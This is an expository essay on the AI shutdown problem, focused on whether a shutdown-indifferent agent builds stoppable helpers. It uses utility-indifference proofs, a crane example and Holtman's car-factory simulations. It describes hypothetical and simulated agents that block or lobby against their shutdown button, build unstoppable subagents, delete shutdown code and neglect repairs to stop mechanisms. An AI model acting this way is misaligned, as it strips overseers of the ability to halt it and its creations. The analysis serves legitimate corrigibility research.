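# Small costs as the deciding factor when a shutdown-indifferent agent builds helpers

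## Indifferent agents and the helpers they build

The shutdown problem is how to design an artificial agent that does useful work and still lets people turn it off. Researchers in AI safety and philosophy have worked on it since about 2010, mostly with proofs and small imagined cases, one of which takes place on a building site.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, imagine an agent that will write the software for all the heavy machinery on a construction project. It can write the software so that the machines halt safely when somebody presses the agent's shutdown button, or it can leave that routine out. The agent is designed to be indifferent to its button, meaning that it expects to do equally well whether or not anybody presses it. Soares and colleagues prove that this agent will not give up any programming time or computing power, however little, to include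 the halt routine. Without the routine, the machines keep running after somebody presses the button and the agent shuts down.

The *parent* is the agent that builds, copies or commissions other agents, and a *helper* is any agent it creates. Helpers include a crane controller, a copy of the parent that runs a side task, and a successor that replaces the parent. A *stop mechanism* is whatever makes a helper halt on command, such as a physical switch, a signal handler (code that runs when a particular signal arrives) or a disposition acquired in training. A helper is *stoppable* if it halts when people order it to, and *unstoppable* if it doesn't, even if the parent can halt it. For example, a crane that takes commands only from the parent's software is unstoppable because the site manager can't halt it.

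### Five requirements

Soares and colleagues wrote down what they wanted from an agent with a shutdown button. In plain words:

1. If someone presses the button, the agent shuts down.
2. The agent has no incentive to keep people from pressing it.
3. The agent has no incentive to press the button itself, or to get someone else to press it.
4. The agent builds helpers, successors included, only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too.
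5. Otherwise the agent gets on with its job.

The building site violates the fourth of the five requirements. An agent could meet the other four perfectly and still leave people with a switch that turns off one computer and nothing else important.

Taking helpers into account also changes what "shut down" means. In the simplest model of the problem, success depends only on whether the agent's last action is to switch itself off. Once the agent can make other agents, success also depends on what it did earlier. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, count the system as shut down only when the agent and any subagents have all stopped, and they treat this separately from the agent's decision to obey. A parent can therefore obey the command fully and still fail to shut down, because a subagent it built earlier is still running. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*,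 splits the requirement in two: the agent must not construct subagents that cannot be shut down, and its successors must inherit its shutdown behaviour. This distinction is useful because a subagent such as a crane controller may be written from scratch, while a successor will probably start from the parent's own code, so making each one stoppable takes different work.

Not every paper keeps the requirement about helpers. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), a proposal for building goals that accept correction, includes it. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley uses three conditions: the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, it doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and it otherwise pursues its goals competently. He leaves helpers for a closing list of open issues. Thorstad also sets them aside in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). This is a reasonable way to simplify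 a hard problem, but a proposal can meet all three conditions and still leave helpers running after the agent shuts down.

A good stop mechanism also takes work to make. Soares and colleagues ask what a shutdown should look like for an agent in the middle of a building job. If the agent drops control of every machine at once, it may endanger people standing nearby. If it first dismantles whatever is half built, parts of the agent have to stay active for hours or days. Working out a safe halt for each kind of machine and writing the code for it takes time the parent could use for building.

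### Why an ordinary goal-seeker resists

Most of the theory assumes an agent that maximises expected utility. A utility function assigns every possible outcome a number, higher for better. For each available action, the agent multiplies each outcome's number by its probability and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the largest total.

In an example from Thornley, an agent's utility is the money it makes. If it leaves its shutdown button alone, it earns $1 now and has a 10% chance of staying on long enough to earn $2 more, for an expected total of $1.20. If it blocks the button, it loses the first dollar but raises its chance of staying on to 90%, for an expected total of $1.80. So it blocks the button, even though its utility doesn't include survival as such. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, makes the same point about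 an agent that produces paperclips: it resists the off-switch because it expects fewer paperclips if it is off. If the programmers then add a shutdown function to its code without changing its goal, and the agent can edit that code, it has the same reason to remove the function.

The agent has the same reason to prefer helpers that can't be stopped, because a helper such as a crane can't do its job while it is shut down. Soares and colleagues list building new agents without shutdown buttons among the options that a sufficiently capable agent would consider, along with disabling its own shutdown code and manipulating the programmers.

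Thorstad objects that a real agent may have many goals at once, including respect for human wishes, and that survival can serve one of those goals without serving the whole set. This seems a fair reply to sweeping claims about all future AI, but it has less force against the model that Soares and colleagues study, where the programmers give the agent a single utility function that they regard as a first attempt and do not trust. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) interrupted seven current language models in the middle of software tasks with stop requests whose sender the models could verify. The models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks, and the worst result for any one model was 11.7%. These tests measure only whether a model itself stops, so they have no bearing on what it would build.

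### Why designers turned to indifference

An obvious repair is to give the agent two utility functions. Until someone orders a shutdown, the agent maximises *normal utility* (U_N), such as the number of floors completed. After that, it maximises *shutdown utility* (U_S), which rewards a safe and complete halt, so it at least wants to shut down once the button is pressed.

The problem arises before the button is pressed, when the agent can compare shutting down with carrying on. If it values shutting down less, it has a reason to keep people away from the button. If it values shutting down more, it has a reason to get the button pressed, and an agent that cannot reach its own button might do something alarming so that people press it. The designers need the agent to value the two outcomes equally and to keep doing so. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent might start out indifferent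 and then win the lottery, which would give it a great deal to lose from shutdown.

Soares and colleagues considered penalizing the agent for guarding its shutdown button or for building helpers without one. They disliked the idea because an agent with a penalty to avoid has a reason to search for whatever the definition of the offence left out. They wanted an agent with no such reason. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had proposed a way to get one, which he called *utility indifference*. A running adjustment compensates the agent so that it always expects equal utility whether or not someone presses the button. In straightforward cases this works, and the agent won't use any resources to make a press more or less likely.

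### The button and the helper

An agent with no stake in its own shutdown may still interfere with the shutdown of others. "Indifferent to shutdown" can mean two things here. An agent is indifferent about its *button* if, with its helpers held fixed, it does equally well whether or not the button is pressed. It is indifferent about its *helper* if it does equally well whether or not the helper can be stopped.

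An agent's indifference to its own shutdown button doesn't determine which helpers it will build. Suppose a parent agent expects 10 units of utility from building stoppable cranes and 8 from building unstoppable ones, whether or not its button is pressed. It is indifferent to the button, and it will always build stoppable cranes. If the two values are swapped, it is still indifferent to the button, but it will always build unstoppable cranes. Its choice depends on which cranes have the higher expected utility, and something other than indifference has to determine that.

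Under utility indifference, the parent chooses between cranes with and without a halt routine according to normal utility. Both kinds can do the same lifting until someone presses the button. They differ after the press, when a site full of runaway machinery would be a disaster by the standard of shutdown utility. The compensation makes up for that loss, however severe, so it doesn't affect the parent's choice. Both totals are 10, minus the utility lost by writing the routine for the crane that has one.

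Arbital describes the same thing happening to a parent's own shutdown code. According to the entry, a self-modifying AI under the earliest version of utility indifference "will not retain a shutdown function". That claim is slightly stronger than the argument behind it supports. Deleting the function does damage in the futures where someone presses the button, but a larger bonus offsets the damage, so the agent ends up no better or worse off. It therefore has no reason to keep the function or to delete it, unless deleting it saves something.

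Thornley reaches much the same conclusion, though he is more hopeful about it. He considers agents of a different design, which have no preference about when they are shut down, and supposes that training has also made them indifferent to what happens after shutdown. He argues that such agents have "little reason" to build unstoppable helpers rather than stoppable ones, since the two behave differently only once people want everything off. He presents this as good news, which it is compared with the money-maker that blocks its button. But by the same argument, these agents also have little reason to build stoppable helpers. Thornley expects that they would need training to build only correctable helpers as a goal in its own right, and he says he is unsure about much of this part of his proposal.

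### Indifference and preferential gaps

So far "indifferent" has meant that an agent values two options equally. An agent can also have no preference between two options without valuing them equally, and how much small costs matter depends on which kind of indifference it has.

Thornley defines preference by choice. An agent prefers one option if it would reliably choose it over the other, and lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose each. If two envelopes each hold three dollar bills, you have no preference between them, but you would take whichever one had an extra penny. This is *indifference*, where any improvement to either option, however small, settles the choice. Now suppose you have two job offers, one as an accountant and one as a clown, at salaries that leave you unable to say which you'd rather have. An extra penny a year for the accountant wouldn't help you decide. Thornley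 calls this a *preferential gap*, a lack of preference that survives a small improvement to either option.

If a parent agent is indifferent between building a crane with a halt routine and building one without it, it will leave the routine out when adding it takes even slightly more computing time. A consideration that decides between options the agent otherwise values equally is a *tiebreaker*, and its size is irrelevant so long as nothing else weighs against it. A parent with a preferential gap between the two kinds of crane need not prefer the one that takes less computing time. Partly for that reason, Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, wants agents to have preferential gaps about when they are shut down. He describes exact equality as a "knife edge" that designers will rarely hit. This is surely true of helpers too, because two ways of writing a crane controller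 will almost never take exactly the same computing time, so an indifferent parent will seldom have a true tie to break at random.

On the building site, small differences in effort and output decide whether the parent builds stoppable cranes, and they do not all favour the same choice. Writing a halt routine from scratch takes work, which favours unstoppable cranes. If the parent starts from existing software that already includes a halt routine, leaving it in takes less work than removing it. Someone may halt a stoppable crane while the rest of the site carries on, and the parent then loses some building. But a parent that cannot halt its own crane when a load slips will also lose some building, so it has a reason to install some kind of stop mechanism, though possibly one that only the parent can use.

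Soares and colleagues saw a conflict between their fourth requirement and their fifth, because every hour an agent spends keeping its helpers stoppable is an hour away from the job. They asked how much time and effort the agent should be willing to spend on this, and did not find an answer. They noted that the amount can't be unlimited, because the agent could then spend its resources repeatedly checking that it is still able to shut down. A utility-indifferent parent will spend no extra time or effort on keeping its helpers stoppable, so whether the site manager can stop the cranes depends on which kind happens to take the parent less time and effort.

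## Why the smallest cost settles the choice

The proof that a utility-indifferent parent will spend nothing on a halt routine is short and uses a three-step model. First the parent takes an action, such as writing the software for a crane. Next it observes whether anyone has pressed its shutdown button. Finally it takes a second action, such as switching itself off. Soares and colleagues assume that, for each possible first action, the parent has a probability for every observation that might follow.

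The parent plans backwards. For each combination of first action and observation, it finds the last action that gives the most utility. It then takes the first action with the highest expected utility, assuming it will take the best last action for whatever it observes.

The parent builds helpers in the first step. By the time anyone presses the button, the crane either has a halt routine or lacks one, and the parent's last action can't change that, so shutdown utility has to depend on both actions. Soares and colleagues say they don't expect anyone to put this kind of button on real machines. They use the model to study correction on a small scale, so their theorems hold exactly for the toy parent but are only suggestive for anything else.

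### The bonus and the penalty

Call the first action a. The parent's utility is then:

- U_N, if nobody presses the button
- U_S + f(a), if somebody does

The extra term f(a) is the compensation:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]

The first term on the right is the normal utility the parent expects after taking action a, given that nobody presses the button. The second is the shutdown utility it expects after taking a, given that somebody presses it. If we write these terms as v_N(a) and v_S(a), the compensation is v_N(a) − v_S(a).

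The first term is a bonus that gives the parent, after a press, the full reward it would have expected without one, so the parent gains nothing by guarding the button. The second term is a penalty that takes away whatever reward the parent expects from shutting down, so it also gains nothing by getting someone to press.

The first action fixes the value of f, so f is a constant by the time the parent chooses its last action. Adding the same number to every remaining option doesn't change their ranking. After a press, the parent therefore does whatever maximises shutdown utility (Theorem 3 in the paper), which means it shuts down as completely as it still can. This is why the definition isn't circular, even though f depends on what the parent will do at the end and the parent makes that choice by maximising a utility that contains f.

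### Why only normal utility counts

In Theorem 4, Soares and colleagues prove that if one first action has a higher v_N than another, the parent prefers it, regardless of how else the two differ.

To see why, take any first action a and look at the two things that can happen next. If nobody presses the button, the parent expects v_N(a). If somebody does, it expects its shutdown utility plus the compensation:

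v_S(a) + f(a) = v_S(a) + v_N(a) − v_S(a) = v_N(a)

The two cases have the same value. If p(a) is the chance of a press after action a, then:

E[U; a] = (1 − p(a)) × v_N(a) + p(a) × v_N(a) = v_N(a)

Both p(a) and v_S(a) have dropped out. The designers wanted to lose p(a), because that removes the parent's stake in its button. But they wanted to keep v_S(a), the only term in which a runaway crane counted against the parent. The same line of algebra removes both, so it's hard to see how to remove p(a) and keep v_S(a) without changing the compensation itself.

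Theorem 6 applies this to a choice between two first actions. Suppose building the unstoppable crane gives the parent ε more normal utility, and building the stoppable one gives it δ more shutdown utility. Then v_N is higher for the unstoppable crane, so by Theorem 4 the parent builds it, no matter how small ε is or how large δ is.

This holds even in the futures where somebody presses the button. The unstoppable crane lowers the parent's shutdown utility by δ but raises its compensation by δ + ε, so the parent gains ε overall. Arbital attributes the problem to the minus sign in the formula and offers a rule of thumb, "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function". Because of that sign, anything that lowers the parent's expected shutdown utility raises its compensation by the same amount.

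### 99 against 100

Suppose a parent agent can build either of two cranes. The stoppable crane has a normal utility of 99, because writing its halt routine takes time worth one unit, and a shutdown utility of 0. The unstoppable crane has a normal utility of 100 and a shutdown utility of −1,000, because it will keep moving after everyone has tried to turn the site off.

| | Stoppable crane | Unstoppable crane |
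|---|---|---|
| Normal utility, no press | 99 | 100 |
| Shutdown utility, after a press | 0 | −1,000 |
| Compensation f | 99 − 0 = 99 | 100 + 1,000 = 1,100 |
| Total, no press | 99 | 100 |
| Total, after a press | 0 + 99 = 99 | −1,000 + 1,100 = 100 |

The parent expects 99 from the stoppable crane and 100 from the unstoppable one, whether the chance of a press is 1% or 90%, so it builds the unstoppable crane. If the damage after a press were a million units instead of a thousand, the compensation would rise to 1,000,100 and the total would still be 100.

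Without compensation, the same parent would choose differently. At a 1% chance of a press, the stoppable crane would be worth 0.99 × 99, or about 98, and the unstoppable one 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000, or 89. The parent would build the stoppable crane whenever it put the chance of a press above roughly one in a thousand. But it would lose 99 units if anyone pressed its button, so it would have a reason to keep people away from the button.

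If the compensation were fixed in advance at 99 for either crane, the parent would again build the stoppable crane unless it thought a press very unlikely, because after a press the stoppable crane would give 99 and the unstoppable one −901. The parent would also be indifferent to its own button, but only until something like the lottery win changed its prospects. To keep the parent indifferent, the compensation has to change whenever its prospects do, including when the parent changes them itself. Arbital considers recalculating the compensation as the work goes on without building the recalculation into the parent's goal, but this also fails, because the parent would disapprove of its own future versions for using a different figure.

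### When the two cranes tie

The parent has a true tie only if the two cranes have exactly equal normal utility, say 100 each. Utility theory doesn't specify which one it builds then. Holtman's proofs in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* need the choice to be predictable, so he suggests, purely as a mathematical convenience, that the agent could pick the shortest sequence of commands and use alphabetical order to choose between sequences of equal length. The commands for building a crane without a halt routine are probably shorter, so a parent that followed this rule would tend to leave the routine out even when including it didn't lower utility.

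A small cost can also push an agent towards safety. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a cruder form of compensation for a system that learns what a person wants by watching what they do. When the system shuts down, it receives whatever it would have expected, on reaching the button, to earn by continuing. It may still avoid the button or turn itself into an agent without one. In one example, the system allows shutdown because avoiding the button would cost it slightly more. The paper treats this as too brittle to rely on, and concludes that this form of indifference also fails to make systems preserve shutdown in their subagents.

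Designers can use the same sensitivity on purpose. *Corrigibility Transformation* first makes an agent indifferent between accepting and rejecting changes to its goal, then adds any positive constant bonus for accepting them. The bonus settles only that choice. If the agent could block an update some other way at no cost, the design gives it no strict reason not to, so the paper recommends making the update system at least slightly costly to disrupt.

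### Acting as if nobody will press the button

According to Theorem 5, the parent chooses its first action exactly as an ordinary maximiser of normal utility would if it believed nobody would press the button. Such an agent expects no benefit from a halt routine that runs only after a press, so it leaves the routine out if including it would reduce normal utility even slightly.

Carey and Everitt reach the same result with a different formal model in *Human Control*. They also give conditions under which utility indifference would still keep people in control. One is that every first action that is best for normal utility, given no shutdown request, must leave the agent some way to obey a request if one comes. On the building site, whichever crane is cheapest for the parent would have to be one that people can stop. This depends on the available cranes and their prices, so the parent's design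 alone cannot guarantee it. Causal indifference, a later design, needs only that some first action leaves a way to obey.

"Believes nobody will press" is a figure of speech. The parent may know that a press is likely, and it will respond properly when one comes. Holtman warns against taking the phrase literally even for his own improved design. In that design, the agent's calculations contain an exact prediction of when the press will come, and the prediction affects what the agent does in some unusual cases.

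The parent in the three-step model averages its normal utility over only those futures in which nobody presses the button, and it can influence which futures those are. Soares and colleagues illustrate this with a coin toss that gives the agent 10 units on heads and nothing on tails. If the agent just watches the toss, it expects 5. If it first builds a small mechanical arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails, the coin lands heads in every future without a press, so the agent expects 10. It therefore builds the arm, and would give up as many as 5 units to do so. The arm does not affect the coin, and the philosopher David Lewis criticised similar reasoning as "managing the news".

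The same thing can distort how the parent values a helper. Suppose a crane is worth 100 units if it works and 20 if it drops a load, which has a 10% chance of happening. Its expected value is 92. Suppose also that the site manager presses the parent's button whenever a load falls, and never otherwise. The parent considers only the futures without a press, and no load falls in those, so it values the crane at 100. It would pay nothing for a device that made falling loads less damaging, even if the device doubled the crane's value after a drop from 20 to 40.

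Soares and colleagues think this problem may be fixable if the agent reasons about what its actions cause instead of averaging over the futures in which nobody has pressed the button. They regard the neglect of helpers as harder to fix, because compensating the agent for what it loses in a shutdown is central to how utility indifference works. They add that Armstrong's own version avoids this neglect but produces an agent that acts on false beliefs and takes bad gambles.

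The formula also breaks down if the parent is certain that somebody will press, because the parent must then calculate what it would earn in futures that have no chance of happening. That value is undefined, like the result of dividing by zero. The 99 and 100 in the table therefore hold for any probability of a press below 1. Holtman had this problem with a simulated agent that was certain of the press. He switched to a compensation that compares a normal-utility agent with a shutdown-utility agent, both starting from the moment of the press, which avoids the undefined term.

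### Two requirements in conflict

Soares and colleagues trace the failure to the conflict between their fourth requirement, on helpers, and their fifth, on getting on with the job. If the fifth means that the parent must act exactly like a normal-utility maximiser until someone presses the button, then it must also choose cranes as that maximiser would. A normal-utility maximiser takes the extra unit even when the result is disastrous by the standard of shutdown utility, because it gives shutdown utility no weight.

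This argument holds however the compensation works, because any design that exactly reproduces a maximiser's behaviour before the press will also reproduce its choice of helpers. The solution is to drop the requirement that the match be exact. A parent willing to give up a single unit of normal utility would build the stoppable crane in the example above. But then somebody has to decide how many units it should be willing to give up, a question Soares and colleagues left open.

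Holtman objects that part of their conclusion comes from how they model the agent. In their model, the parent's utility function sits outside the world, where nothing can damage or rewrite it, so the parent never has a reason to protect it. When he puts the function inside the world, where it can be changed, the agent protects it, including the part that governs shutdown. This is a good reply about the parent's own shutdown behaviour, but it doesn't solve the problem for the cranes, which run on their own software. His basic agent is also still indifferent between a stoppable and an unstoppable helper that cost the same.

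A more recent result suggests that the difficulty could go beyond this one design. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) claims to prove that no agent that maximises the discounted sum of a single reward can meet all five requirements throughout a certain class of decision problems. In these problems the agent can, among other things, switch itself off for a reward of zero or rewire its rewards to receive a constant more than twice the largest ordinary reward. But the option to rewire is a large temptation unrelated to helpers, so the result only indirectly supports the idea that good work and stoppable helpers conflict.

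### The cost balance

Since the parent compares cranes only by normal utility, everything that affects its choice must show up as a difference in normal utility. The literature discusses several such differences, but mostly one at a time. The bookkeeping below doesn't come from any of the papers. It puts the differences into one sum, the *cost balance* (Δ), which is the normal utility expected with the stoppable helper minus that expected with the unstoppable one:

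Δ = C + D − B − L

- B is the cost of *building* the stop mechanism, or of keeping it in working order if the helper already has one. It includes programming time, testing, and any computing power the mechanism uses.
- D is the cost of *deleting* a stop mechanism that the helper inherits from existing software. The parent avoids this cost by leaving the mechanism in, which is why D counts in favour of the stoppable helper. For a helper written from scratch, D is zero.
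- L is the output the parent expects to *lose* because people interrupt the helper. It covers only interruptions that the parent counts, meaning those that happen while nobody has pressed the parent's own button.
- C is the value to the parent of *control*, meaning that it can stop the helper itself. It belongs in the sum only so far as the parent gets this control from the mechanism that people also use. If the parent could install a private switch just as cheaply, C would be zero.

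The parent builds the stoppable helper when Δ is positive and the unstoppable one when Δ is negative. The damage an unstoppable helper would do after a press is not included in the sum, because the compensation has already cancelled it.

In the example of 99 against 100, B is 1 and the other terms are zero, so Δ is −1. Δ can easily change, as in the following cases with invented figures. If the crane software comes with a halt routine that costs 0.1 to maintain and 0.5 to remove, Δ is 0.5 − 0.1, or +0.4, and the parent leaves the routine in. If the software is new and the routine costs 1 to write, but saves the parent 3 units on average by letting it stop a crane when a load slips, Δ is +2. If there is also a 5% chance that people will halt the crane at a cost of 80 units while the rest of the site carries on, L is 4 and Δ falls to −2.

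The terms can also depend on one another. If the site manager presses the parent's button every time a load falls, the futures that the parent counts no longer include those accidents, so C shrinks. If each crane had its own button, the manager could deal with a falling load without shutting down the parent. The parent would then still count the accident and C would keep its value, but each use of a crane's button would add to L.

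For an ideal maximiser only the sign of Δ matters, so a difference of a millionth of a unit settles the choice as surely as a difference of a thousand units. A parent that has to estimate the terms is less predictable. If it believes that a halt routine costs 1.0 and saves 1.1, it will write the routine, but an error of a little over a tenth of a unit in either estimate would reverse the decision. Designers can therefore use the size of Δ to judge how large a mistake the parent can make before it builds the other kind of crane.

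## The cost of building a stop mechanism into a new helper

When the parent writes a helper from scratch, people can stop that helper only if the parent builds in a stop mechanism, at cost B. B includes programming time and other costs, and part of it continues for as long as the helper runs.

### What a stop mechanism uses up

- The parent has to work out what a safe halt is. A water pump can simply lose power, but a crane with a load in the air can't. *Human Control* gives the example of a system that runs an electricity network, where switching it off directly may be dangerous.
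- It has to test the routine as well as write it. To test a halt, the parent must stop the crane, probably many times and with different loads, and the crane does no useful lifting meanwhile.
- The mechanism needs parts, such as a brake or a backup battery. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* points out that a system might put the physical or computing resources of its shutdown button to another use, so even parts that the parent already owns have a price.
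- The helper spends a little computing power checking whether a stop order has arrived.
- The order needs a channel, such as a cable or a radio link, from the people who give it to the machine that obeys.
- All of this needs upkeep. Batteries run down, and an update to the crane's software can break an old halt routine.

The parent has to design a halt routine only once for each kind of helper. If the design costs one unit and the parent builds 100 identical cranes, that comes to 0.01 units per crane, but parts, channels and upkeep add a further cost for every crane. Soares and colleagues expect the parent's reluctance to bear such costs to return whenever it acquires hardware, starts a process or rewrites its own code.

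If a stop mechanism does nothing until somebody presses the parent's button, every item on the list is a pure loss to a parent that plans as if nobody will press it. A less demanding mechanism reduces the loss, but B still favours the unstoppable helper.

An ordinary goal-seeking agent might still have a reason to build a stop mechanism into its helper. Soares and colleagues mention an agent that takes extra trouble to make a new subagent correctable, which helps convince the programmers that the agent itself is correctable. If the programmers then become less likely to shut it down, that may make up for the extra trouble. A utility-indifferent parent gains nothing from making a press of the shutdown button less likely, so it lacks this reason too.

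### Holtman's car factory

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (revised 2020), Holtman tests agents in a simulated car factory. In each time step, the agent can build ten petrol cars or ten electric ones. People prefer petrol cars at first, but they gradually discover disadvantages and press a button that means "stop making petrol cars", by default at the end of step 6. A petrol car earns the agent 2 units before the press and −2 after it, while an electric car always earns 1. Holtman suggests thinking of the press as a new law against selling petrol cars, and of the units as profit margins.

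The agent can also use some of its capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. Holtman writes each action as a symbol, and multiplying the cars by their value gives the reward for each step:

| Symbol | Action | Reward before the press | Reward after the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| `p` | Build 10 petrol cars | 20 | −20 |
| `<` | Build 9 petrol cars and lobby for an earlier press | 18 | −18 |
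| `>` | Build 9 petrol cars and lobby for a later press | 18 | −18 |
| `e` | Build 10 electric cars | 10 | 10 |
| `0` | Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

An *action trace* is a row of these symbols, read from left to right, where `#` marks the button press. For example, `pppppp#eeee` means the agent built petrol cars for six steps, people pressed the button, and the agent then built electric cars for four steps.

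An agent without compensation behaves like this only if it has no power to lobby. In most of the simulations, one lobbying action delays the button press by 0.6 of a step. Each full step of delay gains the agent 10 units, because it earns 20 from petrol cars instead of 10 from electric ones. A lobbying action costs only 2 units, so the agent lobbies heavily. When Holtman adds a compensation term, the agent becomes indifferent to the press and stops lobbying, however much lobbying power it has.

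The indifferent agent also invests as if people will never press the button. In one simulation, it can interrupt petrol car production in step 3 to rebuild the line so that it makes more electric cars. It turns down a line that makes 20 electric cars per step, although this would double its reward in every step after the press. It accepts a line that makes 25, because that earns more than the 20 units it gets from petrol cars, and it starts making electric cars immediately. In another simulation, it interrupts production in step 6 to double its output of petrol cars, and people press the button before it has used the new line. Holtman counts these poor investments among the costs of making an agent correctable. Like the line that makes 20 electric cars, a stop mechanism becomes useful only after the press.

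### Paying for upkeep

Holtman tests upkeep by adding a process that, at step 10, will destroy the factory's ability to make electric cars. The agent can prevent this in step 3 by making one fewer petrol car, which loses it 2 units.

The uncorrected agent accepts the cost, but the plain indifferent agent, which has the compensation and no further repair, refuses it. The indifferent agent's trace starts `pppppp#eee*`, where the star marks the loss of electric production, and continues with only zeros. It could still make petrol cars, but they would earn −20 per step, so it makes nothing for the rest of the factory's life.

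This is a very bad choice judged by the reward that applies after the press. In these simulations, each step's reward counts for 10% less than the reward of the step before. One step of electric production at step 10 is worth 10 units at the time, or about 4.8 when discounted back to step 3. That one step is worth more than twice the cost of the stop mechanism, and the agent loses all the later steps too.

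The agent judges the danger correctly, because Holtman gives it an exact model of its world and lets it search every possible sequence of actions. It refuses to build the stop mechanism into the helper because the compensation makes up for the loss. A repaired version of the agent, with an added penalty for losing the equipment it needs after a button press, does build it in.

The test concerns the parent's own equipment, but the same reasoning should apply to a helper's stop mechanism. If a parent has no use for a crane's halt routine until the parent's own shutdown button is pressed, it won't use any resources to maintain the routine. This problem can arise even if the routine was built properly. The crane may stop perfectly when a site manager inspects it on its first day, then fail to stop a year later because its battery is flat.

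Soares and colleagues want a correctable agent to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least to tell its programmers. The plain indifferent agent has no reason to repair them. Reporting the fault takes much less effort, but it still takes some, so the agent may not do that either.

### Building a second assembly line

Another of Holtman's tests involves an actual helper. In step 3, the parent can interrupt production to build a second assembly line, run by a subagent, that makes only petrol cars. One kind of subagent stops production when the parent signals it. The other can't process the signal and keeps making petrol cars whatever happens. Holtman makes the two equally expensive, so B is zero.

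The uncorrected parent builds the line that can stop because it expects the other line to lose 20 units in every step after the button press, and it receives no compensation for that loss. It builds this safer helper more reliably than the corrected parent does, even though it spends much of its time lobbying to delay the press of its own button.

The plain indifferent parent has no preference between the two kinds of line, because both make the same number of petrol cars and the parent values them as if petrol cars will always be worth 2 units. Holtman's simulator prints every choice that ties for the highest value, and for this parent it prints two traces, one with each kind of line.

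In this simulation, people can't stop the second line directly. They press the parent's button and depend on the parent to pass the order on. The parent can stop the better line, so people can stop it only while the parent cooperates. The indifferent parent cooperates, but late. A signal takes one step to arrive, and the uncorrected parent allows for this by sending it just before the press. The indifferent parent sends it only afterwards, so the second line makes ten more unwanted cars, a loss of 20 units that this parent ignores when it plans.

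The outcomes at unequal prices are inferred from Theorem 6, not taken from the simulation. If the stop function costs one extra petrol car, the cost balance Δ is −2 and the indifferent parent builds the unstoppable line, even though that line will lose 20 units per step after the press. If the line with the stop function is one car cheaper, Δ is +2 and the parent builds that one. Theorem 6 covers a simpler model with only three steps, but Holtman proves that, under certain conditions, an agent with his compensation acts before the press just as a maximiser of normal reward would, which leads to the same choices.

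The uncorrected parent would give up much more for a stop mechanism. Suppose it can't delay the press, which comes after step 6. Avoiding unwanted petrol production in step 7 is worth 20 units at the time, or about 13 valued at step 3. The parent would give up six petrol cars to avoid that one step of production.

But it would do this only because its reward after the press counts petrol cars. Holtman also describes a subagent that makes petrol engines. Engines don't affect the reward, so the parent loses nothing if the engine line keeps running after the press. He concludes that none of his agents, with or without compensation, has a reason to make this line stoppable. If adding the stop function meant making one fewer car, even the uncorrected parent would presumably leave it out.

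### When the mechanism costs almost nothing

Some helpers take little work to make stoppable. *Human Control* notes that pulling the plug may be enough for a simple system. A complicated helper may already contain most of what it needs to stop. A crane has to lower its load and stand still at the end of every shift, so the parent must write that routine anyway. B then covers only making the crane run the routine when a stop order arrives, which might take a few lines of code.

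Testing can also take less work if the stop mechanism is separate from everything else. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* argues for studying systems whose obedience to a shutdown command depends on something like one small verified module. The parent could then check that module without having to show that the rest of the helper's software is free of errors.

Even a small B favours the unstoppable helper, but other terms in the cost balance can outweigh a small B more easily than a large one. If the halt routine costs 0.01 units, the parent will include it if it expects to gain 0.02 units from its own ability to stop the crane. If the routine costs 5 units, that gain is far too small to justify including it.

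These models don't show how large B is in real systems. Holtman chose the figure of one car in the upkeep test for the simulator, and the equal prices in the helper test are an assumption. Neither he nor Soares and colleagues measured the cost of a stop function in working software or machinery. A useful measurement would include testing and upkeep as well as installation, and would leave out anything the helper would have needed anyway, such as the crane's routine for the end of a shift.

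The cost B can even be negative if the parent buys ready-made components. Suppose most crane controllers on the market have a stop function, and one without it must be specially ordered at a higher price. The parent then saves money by buying the stoppable kind. Holtman suggests that society could arrange the market so that stoppable components are always cheaper.

However, a controller with a stop function is only part of a stop mechanism. It also has to be connected to a switch that people can reach, and the parent can decide separately whether to do that. If the controller with the stop function is one unit cheaper than the special order and the cable to the switch costs 0.2 units, buying both saves 0.8 units. But the parent saves the full unit if it leaves out the cable, and the crane then has a stop function that nobody on the site can use.

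## The cost of removing a stop mechanism that a helper inherits

A helper may inherit a stop mechanism if its parent copies itself or adapts controller software that somebody else wrote. The cost of removal, D, covers finding the mechanism, taking it out and checking that the helper still does its job. This cost is the main reason an indifferent parent might build stoppable helpers.

The idea goes back to *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010), the paper that introduced the concept. Armstrong imagines an AI whose motives nobody fully understands. A person sits in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow the AI up at the first hint that it has turned against people. An ordinary goal-seeking AI planning to turn against them would first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong thinks this would be only a slight extra difficulty for a superintelligent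 AI.

Now suppose the AI values being blown up exactly as much as succeeding. Armstrong expects that it would most likely act without touching the explosives, because that plan is simpler and less likely to fail. The detonator would then still work if the person pressed it.

The parent follows the same rule, taking the plan with less work, when it leaves the halt routine out of a new crane. That plan leaves people without a stop mechanism for the crane, although the same rule leaves them with one for the explosives.

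Armstrong's AI has no reason to protect the explosives, though. If the cable to the detonator ran through ground the AI planned to dig up, it would cut the cable if digging around it took even slightly longer.

### Copying a model and changing it

Thornley applies similar reasoning to agents that make other agents. A modern AI model's behaviour depends on its *parameters*, a list of often billions of numbers that developers adjust by training. A parent agent can make an exact copy of itself by copying this list, which takes almost no resources. The copy has the same disposition to shut down as the parent.

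To make a copy that resists shutdown but is otherwise just as capable, the parent has to change some of the copy's weights without damaging its abilities. It probably can't work out the changes by inspecting the weights, so it would have to train the copy further. Thornley points out that this gives the parent an alignment problem, because it has to get the altered copy to do what it wants. He also expects agents to find it difficult and costly to change their own preferences. He adds that people could watch for this kind of retraining more easily than for every possible way of resisting shutdown, partly because the agents he proposes wouldn't give anything up to hide it. Still, he grants that it is hard to ensure agents always prefer to build helpers that can be shut down.

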